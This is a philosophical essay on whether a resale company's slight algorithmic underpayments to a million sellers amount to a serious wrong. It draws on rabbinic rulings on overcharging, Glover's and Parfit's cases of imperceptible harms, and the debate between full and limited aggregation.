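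In the medieval case most like a planned series of overcharges, a group of merchants agreed to charge Jews more than Muslims. The difference was less than a sixth, and everyone knew the price, so the merchants could argue that their customers had accepted it. The Tashbetz, a collection of rulings by the North African rabbi Simeon ben Tzemach Duran, rejects this argument because the customers had no choice but to pay and the sellers intended to overcharge. The ruling is a reason not to presume that people waive small sums they cannot avoid losing. It applies less clearly to someone who can sell a $20 item elsewhere.

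Still, there is a good case that the waiver extends to the resale company. Sellers know that dealers try to buy cheaply. They don't expect a dealer's pricing mistakes to average out to zero, and they accept his offer with that in mind. Warhaftig makes a similar point about expensive boutiques, which need no explicit waiver because their customers know they are paying more. On this view, planning a margin over thousands of deals is a merchant's ordinary business, and a program does it more consistently.

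The number of sellers doesn't obviously weaken the case either. Each seller has to waive only her own loss of $2 a year, and that loss doesn't grow when a million others also sell. If every seller has forgiven her loss, there are no unforgiven losses left to add up.

Much then depends on whether they have really forgiven it. People can expect something without consenting to it, as when they lock up a bicycle because it might be stolen. Aquinas considers the objection that everybody wants to buy cheaply and sell at a high price, so the wish must be natural and innocent. Following Augustine, he answers that a vice can be very common. He gives the example of a man who paid the just price for a book although the seller, not knowing its value, had asked for less. That buyer had the same kind of advantage as the resale company but did not use it.

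People expect a dealer to make a profit, such as the $4 the company already gains at the fair price, but that expectation may not cover the extra 40 cents. Some sellers might regard the 40 cents as ordinary haggling, and others might resent it.

A company that wants to know whether sellers accept small underpayments could ask them. Shneur Zalman permits a shortfall of even a sixth or more if the buyer openly states what the thing is worth and how much he will pay, and says that the seller can have no complaint afterwards. Saying this in every sale was a nuisance in a crowded market, which is a fair reason to presume that sellers consent to trivial shortfalls. A program can easily display the statement 5 million times. A company that would rather not display it probably suspects that some sellers would refuse.

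### Wrongs too small for a court

The 40 cents could also be a real wrong that is too small to pursue. Aquinas argues that human law has to govern people who mostly lack perfect virtue, so it forbids what would destroy their dealings with one another and leaves other wrongs unpunished without approving of them. Divine law, in his view, leaves no wrong unpunished. So when a price differs from the just price by more than a slight amount but no more than half, a court would do nothing, but the gainer still owes compensation.

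Some Jewish authorities think that even small overcharges should be returned. According to Warhaftig, the Sma, a commentary on the Shulchan Aruch, apparently holds that someone who has overcharged by less than a sixth should return the money, although the buyer cannot sue for it. The Steinsaltz Center reports that the Minhat Hinnukh, a later commentary, explains Nachmanides in a similar way, saying that the overcharger should return the money but that nobody obliges him to, because people waive such sums.

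On this account, underpaying a seller by 40 cents is wrong even if it happens only once. But scale does affect whether anyone should act. Establishing the fair price of one used item and proving that the company paid less would cost far more than 40 cents. But a single pricing rule produced all 5 million purchases, and examining that rule once could settle most of what a court needs to know about them. A $2 million shortfall can justify that expense, which is one reason some modern legal systems let many people with small claims sue together.

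A court would still have to decide whose loss to measure. Warhaftig cites a suggestion in the Pitchei Teshuva, a nineteenth-century commentary, for why the rules on overcharging might not protect public property. If someone overcharges a whole community, the refund due to each member may be less than a perutah, and nobody has to refund so little. Warhaftig replies that this argument doesn't apply if the community counts as a single legal person, because that person has lost the whole sum. The company's million sellers have no common fund, so a court couldn't easily treat them as one person.

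## What if the small losses fall on the same person?

A person who loses 40 cents in each of 2,000 deals bears the whole $800 herself, whereas the $2 million total in the resale company's case is spread across a million sellers. The rabbis discussed a loss like hers when they asked why God sent the flood.

In Genesis Rabbah, an ancient collection of rabbinic commentary on Genesis, Rabbi Hanina distinguishes *gezel*, the theft of something worth at least a perutah, from *hamas*, the theft of something worth less. Genesis uses the word *hamas* for the sin of Noah's generation. A man would bring out a basket full of lupin beans, and one person after another would take less than a perutah's worth, so he had no legal claim against any of them. Schwartz (2011), in *Small Crimes, Big Punishment*, points out that the seller still lost a significant amount of property. In a parallel passage of the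 Jerusalem Talmud, which Yeshiva.co summarises, the thieves end up taking practically everything the man owns.

A court that tests each theft separately against the one-perutah limit will dismiss all of them, even if together they empty the basket. Rabbi Hanina clearly doesn't conclude that the thieves did nothing wrong, but he doesn't explain whether each thief is responsible for a handful of beans or for the whole basket.

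### The bandits and the beans

Glover (2003), in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of a 1975 essay, imagines a hundred unarmed villagers eating lunch. A hundred hungry, armed bandits arrive, and each takes one villager's meal. Each bandit has plainly harmed somebody. A week later they want to do it again, but some of them now have moral doubts. One bandit finds a way around these doubts. The bandits tie up the villagers and find 100 beans in each bowl. Since nobody would notice the pleasure of a single bean, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl.

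Each bandit eats 100 beans and every villager goes hungry, as in the first raid. In Glover's text, quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013), the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm".

Glover thinks this reasoning confuses two kinds of threshold. An election has an absolute threshold, so a vote that doesn't tip the result has no effect on who wins. In a power shortage, by contrast, someone who keeps a heater on might lengthen the power cut by a hundredth of a second for everyone. Nobody would notice, but the effect is real, and it grows with each person who does the same. Glover calls the point at which people can tell the difference a discrimination threshold.

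For harms that come in degrees, he proposes the principle of divisibility, under which an act whose effect is too small to notice still causes a fraction of a noticeable harm. If it takes a hundred such acts to cause a noticeable harm, each causes a hundredth of it. So each bandit in the second raid has caused each of a hundred people a hundredth of the harm of losing lunch. That comes to 100 beans, or one lunch, the same as in the first raid.

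Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, finds Glover's argument for the principle rather weak because it only points to the unwelcome results of rejecting the principle. The argument doesn't explain why an unnoticed loss is still a loss.

### The harmless torturers

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) replaces the beans with electric shocks. McMahan's *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (2021) gives a slightly modified version, in which a thousand torturers each give their own victim a thousand simultaneous shocks for eight hours. Nobody could feel one shock alone, but a thousand cause agony. In the second case, each torturer gives one shock to each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer exactly as before, although no torturer makes a difference that any victim could feel. Parfit calls the second group the Harmless Torturers and holds that each of them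 acts just as wrongly as a torturer with one victim.

He offers two explanations. Pain might get worse without the victim noticing, in which case each torturer adds a little to the suffering of a thousand people, which adds up to a great deal. Or an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

The two explanations lead to different conclusions about the Single Torturer. He gives the same tiny shock to a thousand people who are about to suffer, from natural causes, as much pain as the other 999 shocks would have inflicted. The first explanation implies that his act is wrong, but the second doesn't, because the act belongs to no harmful set of human acts. In a later printing, Parfit wrote that he preferred the first because he couldn't see why it should matter whether someone produces bad effects together with other people or with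 nature. He still recommended the second, as less controversial, to readers who disagreed.

### Can a contribution that nobody notices matter?

The philosopher Shelly Kagan argued in 2011 that some contribution must make a noticeable difference. Suppose we turn up the current one notch at a time and keep asking the victim whether she is in pain. She says no at the start and yes at the end, so her answer must change at some notch. Nobody knows in advance which one, so each torturer takes a small risk of causing the change, and that risk is a reason not to press the button.

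Julia Nefsky replied that a change in the victim's answer needn't mean a change in what she feels. As Spiekermann puts it, the victim could consistently say that this notch feels just like the last one and that she is now in pain. Kagan can drop her answers from his argument and simply claim that a thousand steps that make no difference can't add up to agony. But according to Nefsky, that treats a vague boundary as sharp, and the same reasoning would prove that we can make a man bald by pulling out one hair.

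In *No Free Lunch*, Barnett tries to avoid both problems. Ten thousand thirsty travellers stand on a staircase, one on each of its 10,000 steps. The canteen on the first step contains one drop of water, the canteen on the second contains two, and so on up to a full pint. The traveller at the bottom suggests that she move to the top and everybody else move down one step, so that each of the others loses only one drop. If a single drop never affects anyone's suffering, the move relieves her thirst without making anyone else suffer more.

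But after the move there is still one traveller on each step, with the same canteens. If the travellers all feel thirst in the same way, the group can't be suffering less than before. So at least some of the lost drops must have made somebody worse off.

Critics have questioned Barnett's assumptions about the well-being of groups. Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, avoids those assumptions by using one victim and a lottery. The victim faces a machine that causes no discomfort at level 0 and horrible discomfort at level 1,000, and she can't tell neighbouring levels apart. A fair lottery is about to pick a level from 0 to 999. Someone offers to add one to whatever level it picks.

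Both lotteries give the same chances of levels 1 to 999, but the second replaces a one-in-a-thousand chance of no discomfort with an equal chance of the worst possible discomfort, so it is clearly worse for her. Yet if no single step ever makes her worse off, moving from the first lottery to the second can't make her worse off either. Elga concludes that we can't believe both that no single step makes her worse off and that an act is permissible whenever it is sure not to make its victim worse off. The excuse that a single act makes no difference relies on both beliefs.

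This argument is harder to reject than Kagan's because it doesn't depend on what the victim reports or require a sharp boundary that anyone could find.

### Why money is easier than pain

Most of this dispute does not arise with money. Someone who gets 40 cents less than a fair price has 40 cents less, whether or not she notices. Spiekermann imagines a victim who watches a voltmeter and sees increases in current that she can't feel. A bank balance shows small losses in the same way, but it records the loss itself rather than a cause of harm. Each 40-cent loss is the same size, so 2,000 of them total $800.

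One could object that money matters only for what it lets people do. Perhaps losing 40 cents makes no difference to her life, and only losing the $800 does. The old puzzle would then return in a milder form, because many purchases have an absolute threshold. Suppose the losses leave her unable to pay for a repair she needs. One of the 2,000 deals took her money below the price. If she can't tell which, and each is equally likely, each deal had a 1-in-2,000 chance of leaving her unable to pay for it. That is Kagan's argument, and it works better here because the repair shop's price is a sharp boundary.

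A buyer who keeps 40 cents too much has taken more than a fair share, even if the seller would never have spent the money.

### When one system takes the whole $800

Suppose first that she made all 2,000 deals with a single company's system. The company can't defend itself by pointing out how little it took each time. Spiekermann, drawing on work by Chrisoula Andreou, makes a similar point about pollution. One short pleasure drive may have no noticeable effect, but we can still judge the driver's emissions over the year. We can judge the company, too, by everything it took from her that year.

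A de minimis threshold of 50 cents a deal would excuse every purchase and let the company take nearly $1,000 a year from her. A limit on each person's yearly loss would work much better. The presumption that people forgive small sums is also a weak defense for the company, since someone who forgives a 40-cent shortfall may well object to losing $800.

Someone who loses $800 over 2,000 deals, rather than in a single sale, has many chances to stop dealing with the company. A person who knew about the shortfall and carried on would therefore have a weaker complaint, but few people would ever find out.

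### When 500 systems each take a little

Now suppose that the same 2,000 deals are with 500 unrelated companies, four deals each. Each company takes $1.60 from her over the year, and she still loses $800. Every company can truthfully say that it cost her less than the price of a cup of coffee.

Under the principle of divisibility, each company is responsible for its own $1.60. If all the companies repaid their shares, which total $800, she would be no worse off than after fair deals. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, objected that Parfit assumes there is an easy, practical way to work out the responsibility for each act from the total effect of a set of acts. That objection is weaker for money than for pain, because the companies' records can show who took what. She would still find it hard to collect, since no single claim is worth pursuing.

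It is less clear whether taking $1.60 from her is worse than taking it from somebody who loses nothing else. McMahan's view implies it can be. He argues that a tiny harm is more seriously wrong when it adds to a very great one, partly because any further harm matters more to a person who is already badly off. On this view it doesn't matter whether the rest of the harm comes from partners, strangers or nature. He imagines a man who learns that 999 people will together torture a group of victims. He can't contact the torturers and they don't know he exists, but he adds his own tiny shock at the same moment. McMahan thinks this is no less wrong than what the other 999 do.

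So the companies can't excuse themselves just by saying they never agreed on anything. Katz reaches a related conclusion about consumers who buy from firms that do wrong. Buying something is hardly joining a group action, but it can still contribute causally to the wrong, even when it makes no difference to the outcome.

There are two reasons to be careful in applying McMahan's view to the 500 companies. First, his torturers add to agony, and for many people losing $800 a year is far from agony. The loss is 0.8% of a $100,000 income but 5% of a $16,000 income, so the view applies best to people who were already struggling. Second, McMahan accepts that a torturer who merely hopes others will join in may be less culpable than one who is sure they will. A company that knows nothing about its counterparts' other deals has a better excuse than either.

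That excuse would get weaker if such systems became common. A company that buys from the public in a market full of similar software should suspect that its sellers lose a little nearly everywhere, even if it can't name the other buyers.

Parfit's appeal to sets of acts also depends on what others do and know. His first version required that enough people, but not too many, act in the same way, and it assumed common knowledge. Spiekermann notes that Parfit retracted that version after criticism. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* defends the basic idea, arguing that an act can be wrong as one of a harmful set even if taking part has no moral weight of its own. So the companies needn't have formed a group for their acts to be wrong as a set. But it doesn't follow that each company owes her the whole $800, and it is hard to see why one that took $1.60 should.

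The 500 companies probably deal with many other people too. If a million people each deal with all 500, every company collects $1.6 million and every person loses $800. Each company's books show that it took no more than $1.60 from any of its million victims, while each victim's records show losses to 500 companies. Glover's village has the same structure, since every bandit takes a trivial amount from everybody.

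Parfit made a similar point about repetition, which Philosophy, et cetera's *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) discusses. Suppose a million people must repeatedly choose between saving one of them from half a million minutes of pain and saving all the others from one minute each. If they always help the one, which seems kinder, then by the time everybody has had a turn, each person has avoided half a million minutes of pain but suffered about a million, roughly an extra year of pain.

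A reader of that post objected that a million such choices may be wrong together even if no single one is. One of the 500 companies could say the same about its own pricing. That defence is fair if hardly any other company underpays people, but poor if the company knows the practice is widespread.

### Do systems that share a model count as one taker?

Some of the 500 systems may run on the same AI model or use the same pricing method. Whether that makes them a single taker depends mostly on who owns them and keeps the money.

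If one company operates all 500 systems, or has split its business among 500 subsidiaries, it is one taker and is responsible for the full $800. Otherwise any company could escape responsibility by dividing itself up. McMahan cites Philip Pettit, who warned that without corporate responsibility people could organise themselves to cause harm without any of them being fully responsible for it. Glover's bandits did something similar when they stopped taking whole lunches.

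If 500 independent companies buy their software from one vendor, each keeps its own gains, so each is still a separate taker. But the vendor's software affected all 2,000 deals, so if the vendor built in the tilt, or knew about it and sold the software anyway, it shares responsibility for the whole $800, even if it earned only a fee.

Alternatively, each of the 500 systems may have learned to underpay by itself, much as pricing algorithms have learned to overcharge in experiments. Nobody would then have chosen the shared method or made a decision about the total, so it would matter more what each company should have known about its own system.

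Shared software also affects how much she loses. Suppose each of the 500 systems has a fixed bias of 40 cents a deal, independent of the others and equally likely to favour her or the company. She would gain or lose $1.60 from each system over the year, and most of these amounts would cancel out, typically leaving her about $36 ahead or behind ($1.60 times the square root of 500). If all 500 systems share the same bias against her, she loses $800. Small losses to separate companies can therefore add up to a serious one when the companies use the same model, even if they would not with different models.

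Shared software also makes the loss easier to prevent. On Spiekermann's account, an act can be wrong because it might combine with enough others for the victim to feel their total effect. But it adds to the expected harm only if there is some chance that all the others in that group will contribute, and some chance that none of them will. If the others' choices are already fixed, one more contribution may change nothing. Systems that run on the same model tend to change together. A company that fixed only its own system would save her $1.60, while the vendor could remove the tilt from all 500 with a single update, which is a good reason to hold the vendor responsible.

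### One bean from each of a million bowls

In Glover's village, every victim loses a whole lunch. Under the principle of divisibility, each bandit does one lunch's worth of harm, a hundredth of a lunch to each of a hundred people. Adding up losses to different people seems natural here because all of them go hungry.

The resale company in the running example is more like a lone bandit who takes one bean from each of a million bowls. He leaves with enough beans for 10,000 lunches, and nobody misses a meal. Glover himself doubted that such acts cause any harm if they never add up to something noticeable. He was inclined to count the harm as zero when only one person in a country keeps using electricity after an appeal to save it. That seems too lenient for money, because each seller really is missing 40 cents, though a real loss can still be trivial.

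McMahan describes a group he calls the Inflictors, who are like the Harmless Torturers except that their victims don't overlap. Each Inflictor gives a barely noticeable pain to a thousand people, and each victim suffers only that one pain. An Inflictor causes as much total pain as a Harmless Torturer, but McMahan thinks her act is much less seriously wrong. Even if each Inflictor had 5,000 victims, and so caused five times as much pain, he would find it hard to believe that her act was as wrong as a Harmless Torturer's. The principle of divisibility gives us a reason to count every bean the lone bandit takes, but it doesn't show that taking one bean from each of a million people is a grave wrong.

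## Do small losses to different people add up to a serious wrong?

The company's million sellers lose only $2 a year each, so whether their losses are serious may depend on whether we can add them up. Philosophers have argued about this mostly through rescue cases, in which many people with little to lose compete for help against one person with a great deal to lose. Nobody in these cases has treated anyone unfairly, so we can't judge the company from them alone.

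### The man in the transmitter room

The best-known case comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), and Bourguignon and Mossé retell it in *How to Count Sore Throats*. Jones has had an accident in a broadcasting station and is getting agonising electric shocks. We can save him by turning off the power, but a great many viewers will then miss the end of the World Cup final.

It seems clear that we should save Jones, however many people are watching. But if each viewer's enjoyment counts for something and we may add it up, then with enough viewers we should leave him there.

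Scanlon avoids this by comparing people one at a time. In his theory, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. To test a principle, we compare one person's strongest objection to it with another person's strongest objection to the alternative, a method called pairwise comparison. Jones can object to being left in agony, and a viewer can object to missing the end of a football match. No viewer can add the other viewers' disappointment to her own, because she doesn't feel it. Jones has the stronger objection in every pairing, so we turn off the power.

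In *Why sore throats don't aggregate against a life, but arms do*, Voorhoeve draws on the philosopher Frances Kamm to give a reason for comparing people in this way. We imagine ourselves in each person's position in turn, caring about our own interests as much as morality allows. Someone who can save either her own arm or a stranger's life may save her arm, but she must save the stranger if the alternative is only to spare herself a sore throat. So each of a million people with sore throats would agree that the stranger's claim comes before her own. Adding up their sore throats to outweigh his life would override a judgement they all share.

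### Headaches and a life

Norcross (1997) argues in *Comparing Harms* that small harms to different people can add up. He thinks consequentialists, who judge acts by how good their outcomes are, should accept that it would be permissible to kill an innocent person to prevent a large enough finite number of minor headaches.

His argument moves from death to headaches in small steps. Some large number of mutilations is worse than one death, and some larger number of broken ankles is worse than those mutilations. Enough sprained ankles are worse than the broken ones, and enough mild headaches are worse than the sprains. Suppose "worse than" is transitive, meaning that an outcome worse than a second one is also worse than everything the second one is worse than. Then enough mild headaches are worse than a death.

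Anyone who rejects this conclusion must either reject a step in the chain or give up transitivity, as the philosopher Larry Temkin does. Rejecting a step means holding that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe, at the top of the chain, or that one sprained ankle is worse than headaches for billions of people, at the bottom. Norcross finds transitivity far more plausible than the intuition about headaches.

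The chain is easier to follow with money, because a $2 loss differs from a $10,000 loss only in size, whereas a headache is a very different thing from a death. Enough $2 losses seem to outweigh one $4 loss, enough $4 losses seem to outweigh one $8 loss, and thirteen doublings take us past $10,000.

Norcross adds that most people already accept a similar trade-off on the roads. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would almost certainly save many American lives every year, and higher limits mainly offer convenience. Yet few people think the country is obliged to impose the lower one. This comparison is weaker than the chain because nearly everyone who runs the extra risk also gets the faster journeys, so a driver can weigh her own convenience against her own small risk without adding up gains and losses across people.

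Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since about five of them would probably die. But it is also better, on this argument, for five million people to run that risk than for all of them to have a headache for a day. If both judgements are right, one death is better than five million such headaches.

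### Counting only claims of similar size

Few people who would save Jones want to ignore numbers altogether. If we can save either one person from death or 1,000 others from full-body paralysis, Bourguignon and Mossé think we should prevent the paralyses. Scanlon allows for this in a passage quoted in Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* (2017), where he writes that the numbers matter if the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one. Philosophers call this position limited aggregation, or the relevance view.

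Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, gives it an exact form, which Tomlin sets out in five clauses. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help. Claims compete when we can't satisfy them all. A claim is stronger the more its holder would gain from help and the worse off she would be without it. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

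Mann (2026) defends the relevance view in a doctoral thesis and applies it to Norcross's case. On this view, a claim to be spared a headache is so much weaker than a claim to be spared an early death that no number of headaches can outweigh the death.

It is hard to say how close in seriousness smaller claims must be to a larger one before they can add up against it. Voorhoeve proposes that smaller claims may add up against a life only if each person could permissibly put her own claim before a stranger's life in a one-to-one conflict. By that test, lost arms can add up against a life but sore throats can't. Kamm has drawn the line much higher, arguing that even 10,000 people facing paraplegia can't outweigh one death, and Voorhoeve calls it absurd to expect a public health service to follow her. His later *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (2017) argues that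 we should count a person's claim only if we could sympathise with her wish to put it before the strongest competing claim.

Most objections to limited aggregation concern groups whose members have claims of different sizes. Tomlin imagines a lifeboat crew who can reach either 100 people facing a mild impairment or ten people facing a severe one. Mild impairments are close enough to severe ones to count, and 100 of them outweigh the ten, so the crew sets off towards the 100. Then they hear that someone in that group is dying. If we measure every claim against the strongest one, the mild impairments are now too small to count. The ten severe impairments outweigh the one death, so learning about the dying person requires the crew to turn away from him.

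We could instead measure each claim only against the claims it competes with. The crew can then carry on, but Tomlin finds a different problem. Suppose one group contains a dying person, and the other contains ten people with severe impairments whose claims together only just outweigh his. Add one person with a mild impairment to the dying person's group and a billion such people to the other. The one mild impairment counts because it competes only with severe and mild ones, but the billion don't count because they compete with a death. The single extra claim can tip the balance, so on this view we should save two people and leave the billion and ten.

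*Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (Hart, 2024) uses hospital wards to restate a dilemma from the philosopher Joe Horton. Five people about to lose a limb outweigh one dying man, and 1,000 people about to lose a finger outweigh 100 people about to become paraplegic. If we faced these choices separately, we would help the people losing limbs and the people losing fingers.

Now the hospital puts the dying man in a ward with the 100 future paraplegics, and the people losing limbs in a ward with those losing fingers. The dying man's claim alone would have outweighed the claims of everyone losing a finger, and the patients who joined him have far stronger claims than those who joined them. So it would be very odd to abandon him. But if we help his ward, we help the two groups that lost when we considered them separately.

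Hart argues that every version of limited aggregation sometimes has this second result, and that it isn't so bad. He compares it to football, where a side can be weaker in every position and still win because its players combine well. The comparison is fair up to a point, but players help one another, and it is less obvious how one person's losing a finger affects the claim of someone losing a limb.

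*A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (Kowalczyk, 2024) adds uncertainty. A ship's captain carries medicine. Without it, the one inhabitant of island A will die, 1,000 people on island B will each lose an arm, and a million people on island C will each lose a finger. Limited aggregation favours B over A and C over B, because in each pair the harms are close in size and the larger group suffers more in total. But it favours A over C, because a finger is too small a loss to count against a life.

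Then fog comes down. The captain knows she is near one island and can reach one other with some delay, and three situations are equally likely: A is near and B far, B is near and C far, or C is near and A far. Limited aggregation favours the far island in each of them, so it seems she should head there. But every islander has a one-in-three chance of rescue whichever way she steers, and those she saves on the far island will have had a stressful wait. All of them would therefore prefer her to head for the near one.

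A defender can avoid the clash by applying the relevance test to each person's expected harm instead of their actual harm, but the captain would then choose an island that she knows she would reject if the fog lifted. Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, appeals to risk to argue that no view of this partial kind can be adequate.

The resale company's sellers all lose the same amount, so the puzzles about mixed groups hardly affect them. The arguments from risk do affect them, as we will see when the sellers and the victim of a larger loss compete for help.

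### When the taker has the most at stake

Pairwise comparison gives a surprising result for the resale company. A rule that forbids it to underpay by 40 cents costs it $2 million a year, while a rule that allows the underpayment costs each seller $2. Compared one against one, the company's objection is a million times larger than any seller's, and no seller may add the other sellers' losses to her own. The reasoning that put Jones ahead of the viewers seems to put the company ahead of its sellers.

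A company has no well-being, so the objection to forbidding the practice must belong to its owners. If a million shareholders divide the $2 million equally, each gains $2, the same amount each seller loses. A sole owner would gain all $2 million. So the objection gets stronger as fewer people share the proceeds, which is the opposite of what one would expect.

The sole owner's wealth weakens his objection, but not by much. Economists often assume that the value of a small gain depends on its size relative to what a person already has. On that assumption, $2 matters as much to a seller who owns $20,000 as $2 million matters to an owner with $20 billion. The seller's objection would be stronger only if the owner had more than $20 billion.

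Limited aggregation, which lets weaker claims add up against a stronger one only if they are close enough to it in strength, does not obviously help the sellers either. For an owner with $20 million, the $2 million at stake is a tenth of his wealth, while $2 is a ten-thousandth of a seller's. Each seller's claim is then about a thousand times weaker than the owner's, which is unlikely to be close enough to count, and if one such claim doesn't count, neither do a million of them.

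The natural answer is that the company has no valid claim to the $2 million. A burglar can't object to the law against burglary just because he would lose what he stole. Voorhoeve's account allows for this answer, since it permits people to put their own interests first only when nothing else, such as another person's rights, forbids it.

This answer risks being circular. Pairwise comparison was supposed to tell us whether it is wrong to take the 40 cents, so we can't begin by leaving out the company's loss because the gain is wrong. The burglar's case avoids this problem because we know who owns the goods before we compare anything. In the company's case, we have to use the fair price to settle what the company is entitled to. If an equal split is fair, as the running example assumes, the company has no claim to more than $4 of each deal's surplus. But someone who accepts the view in the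 *Sefer ha-Chinuch* that merchants may stray a little from the fair price will reply that the company does have a claim to what it gains within that margin. The benchmark can show that the company got more than half, but we need a further argument to show that the company may not keep the extra.

Scanlon's theory suggests another answer, with less risk of circularity. He assesses a principle by what would happen if people generally acted on it. A principle that allowed this company to underpay slightly would allow every other company to do the same. Someone who makes 2,000 deals a year would then lose $800 a year. She could object to that loss on her own behalf, so the argument doesn't require adding up losses across people.

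If the company has a sole owner, he still gains $2 million, far more than she loses. But her $800 loss is 4% of $20,000, and his gain is 4% of $50 million. Once we allow for wealth, her objection is stronger than that of any sole owner with more than about $50 million. If she lost only $2 a year, her objection could be stronger only if the owner had more than $20 billion.

This is the most promising way to defend the sellers while comparing people one at a time, but it has limits. She may get some of the $800 back if competition forces companies to pass on their gains as lower prices. A company could also propose a narrower principle, that firms may underpay slightly as long as few others do. Each person, including her, could then object only to losing a few dollars. The argument works best where underpaying is already common or likely to become so.

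We could also compare the parties deal by deal. In a single purchase the company gains 40 cents and the seller loses 40 cents, so their claims are equal. According to *On the Moral Importance of Numbers*, Kamm and Scanlon both argue that we can favour the larger of two groups with equal claims without adding the claims together. That would favour the sellers if a million of them faced one owner who wanted 40 cents in total. But the company's owner wants 40 cents from each purchase, so each deal has one person on each side.

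When two claims tie, Bourguignon and Mossé assume that fairness requires a random choice. So the company could toss a coin before each purchase, paying the full $20 on heads and underpaying on tails. It would still make about $1 million a year from underpaying. Splitting the claims by deal would also weaken the case of the person who loses $800, because she would have only a long series of 40-cent objections. If she may add up her losses, it is hard to see why the owner may not add up his gains.

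The coin toss seems wrong because it treats the 40 cents as a windfall that neither side has more right to. The seller could object that her share is unfair, regardless of how much better off the money would make her. Scanlon allows such objections, since on his theory people can reject a principle for reasons other than its effect on their well-being.

Bourguignon and Mossé's sore throat example helps show how this could work. Suppose we can save either one life, or a different life and also cure a third person's sore throat. Many people think we should toss a coin, as if the sore throat weren't there. Bourguignon and Mossé explain that if we choose based on the sore throat, one of the two dying people loses a fair 50% chance of living, and a sore throat is too trivial to justify that.

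They then ask what happens when very many people need rescue and each person's fair chance is tiny. On one view, the claim to a fair chance weakens as the chance shrinks, while on another it keeps significant weight however small the chance becomes. If a claim to a fair share of a deal also kept its weight when the share was small, a seller who lost 40 cents could have a much stronger objection than the amount suggests.

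The seriousness of the unfairness must depend at least partly on the amount, or a shortfall of 40 cents would be as bad as one of $800. But sometimes the money hardly matters. The Jewish customers whom medieval merchants charged more than Muslims had good reason to be angry at being singled out, however small the sum. The resale company underpays every seller by the same 40 cents, so a seller who finds out has less reason to feel insulted. Her objection to unfairness is probably real but mild.

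A mild objection may show that the practice is wrong if the company's only reply is that it would lose money it had no claim to. But by that reasoning, a loss of one cent would also show that it is wrong. To judge whether the practice is seriously wrong, we have to add up the million losses.

### Adding up the losses

The strongest argument for full aggregation, the view that every loss counts however small, is a calculation. Suppose each person has $20,000 and her well-being equals the natural logarithm of her wealth, which is a standard way to represent equal percentage losses as equally bad. Losing $10,000 then lowers her well-being by ln(20,000) − ln(10,000) = ln 2, or about 0.69 units, while losing $2 lowers it by about 0.0001 units.

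The table compares three ways of taking about $2 million.

| People affected | Loss per person | Units lost per person | Total units lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | $2 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| 200 | $10,000 | 0.69 | 139 |
| 101 | $19,800 | 4.61 | 465 |

Spreading losses across many people makes them less harmful, because each person gives up the dollars they need least. This reduces the harm modestly if the alternative is taking half of what 200 people own, and much more if the alternative is leaving 101 people almost destitute.

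But the total never falls below 100 units, even if 200 million people lose a cent each, because one dollar is worth about 1/20,000 of a unit at a wealth of $20,000 and the losses add up to $2 million. A defender of full aggregation can therefore say that the company does as much harm as someone who takes $10,000 from each of 144 people, which most of us would call very serious.

The exact figures depend on using a logarithm. A formula that gave more weight to poverty would widen the gaps between the rows. The first row would not drop to zero under any smooth formula on which more money always makes people better off, because even a small loss would then make someone worse off.

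The table leaves out the people who gain. If the money goes to one owner with $20 million, he gains about 0.1 units, so the net harm is still almost 100 units. If it goes to a million shareholders who also have $20,000 each, they gain almost the full 100 units that the sellers lose, and there is almost no net harm. The sellers get the same unfair price in both cases. So someone who wants the total to measure exploitation has to add up unfair losses and decide how much each one counts, rather than simply add up changes in well-being.

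### Widespread without being grave

The opposing view is that the practice can't be a serious wrong because nobody has a serious complaint. A million colds may cause a country more lost work than a deadly disease that strikes a handful of people, but a cold is still a minor illness. In the same way, the company may have committed a million trivial wrongs without committing a serious one.

On this view, a government may still have good reason to stop the company, just as a health ministry may have good reason to spend a lot of money on preventing colds. Prevention is worth more effort as the total harm grows, but how badly the company has treated anyone still depends on the size of each person's complaint.

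The two sides disagree in practice when resources are scarce. Suppose a consumer regulator has enough staff for only one investigation. It can stop either the resale company or a fraudster who is about to take $10,000 from one person with $20,000. On the figures above, stopping the company prevents a loss of 100 units, and stopping the fraudster prevents a loss of 0.69 units. Full aggregation therefore favours stopping the company.

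Limited aggregation implies that the regulator should stop the fraudster rather than the company. We could hardly sympathise with a seller who wanted the regulator to save her $2 before a stranger's $10,000, so by Voorhoeve's test her claim doesn't count. That would be true even if the company had a billion sellers. Many people will find this the better answer, at least when they imagine meeting the fraudster's victim.

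Now suppose the fraudster will pick his victim at random from the million sellers. Stopping the company would save each seller $2, while stopping the fraudster would spare her a one-in-a-million risk of losing $10,000, which is an average loss of about one cent. Few sellers would pay $2 to insure against that risk, so practically all of them would want the regulator to stop the company.

Kowalczyk describes an older puzzle with this structure. Without help, one shipwrecked passenger will die of thirst and the others will get migraines, but none of them knows which they face. Each is much more likely to benefit if the rescuer helps the others instead of the one who is dying.

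A defender of limited aggregation can answer that somebody will still lose $10,000, and that it is little comfort to him that he would have accepted the risk. This reply is strong when the loss is a life, because people who have been spared a headache can't do anything for someone who has died. But when the loss is money, the people who gain can repay it. If the regulator stops the company, each seller is $2 better off, and one cent from each of them would repay the victim in full.

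Collecting one cent from each of a million people would cost far more than the $10,000 it raised, but a government can compensate a victim out of taxes. The main reason for refusing to add up many people's small losses is to keep one person from suffering something terrible for the sake of trivial benefits to others. That reason largely disappears when the others can compensate that person at almost no cost to themselves. We can therefore add up small sums of money with fewer qualms than headaches or sore throats.

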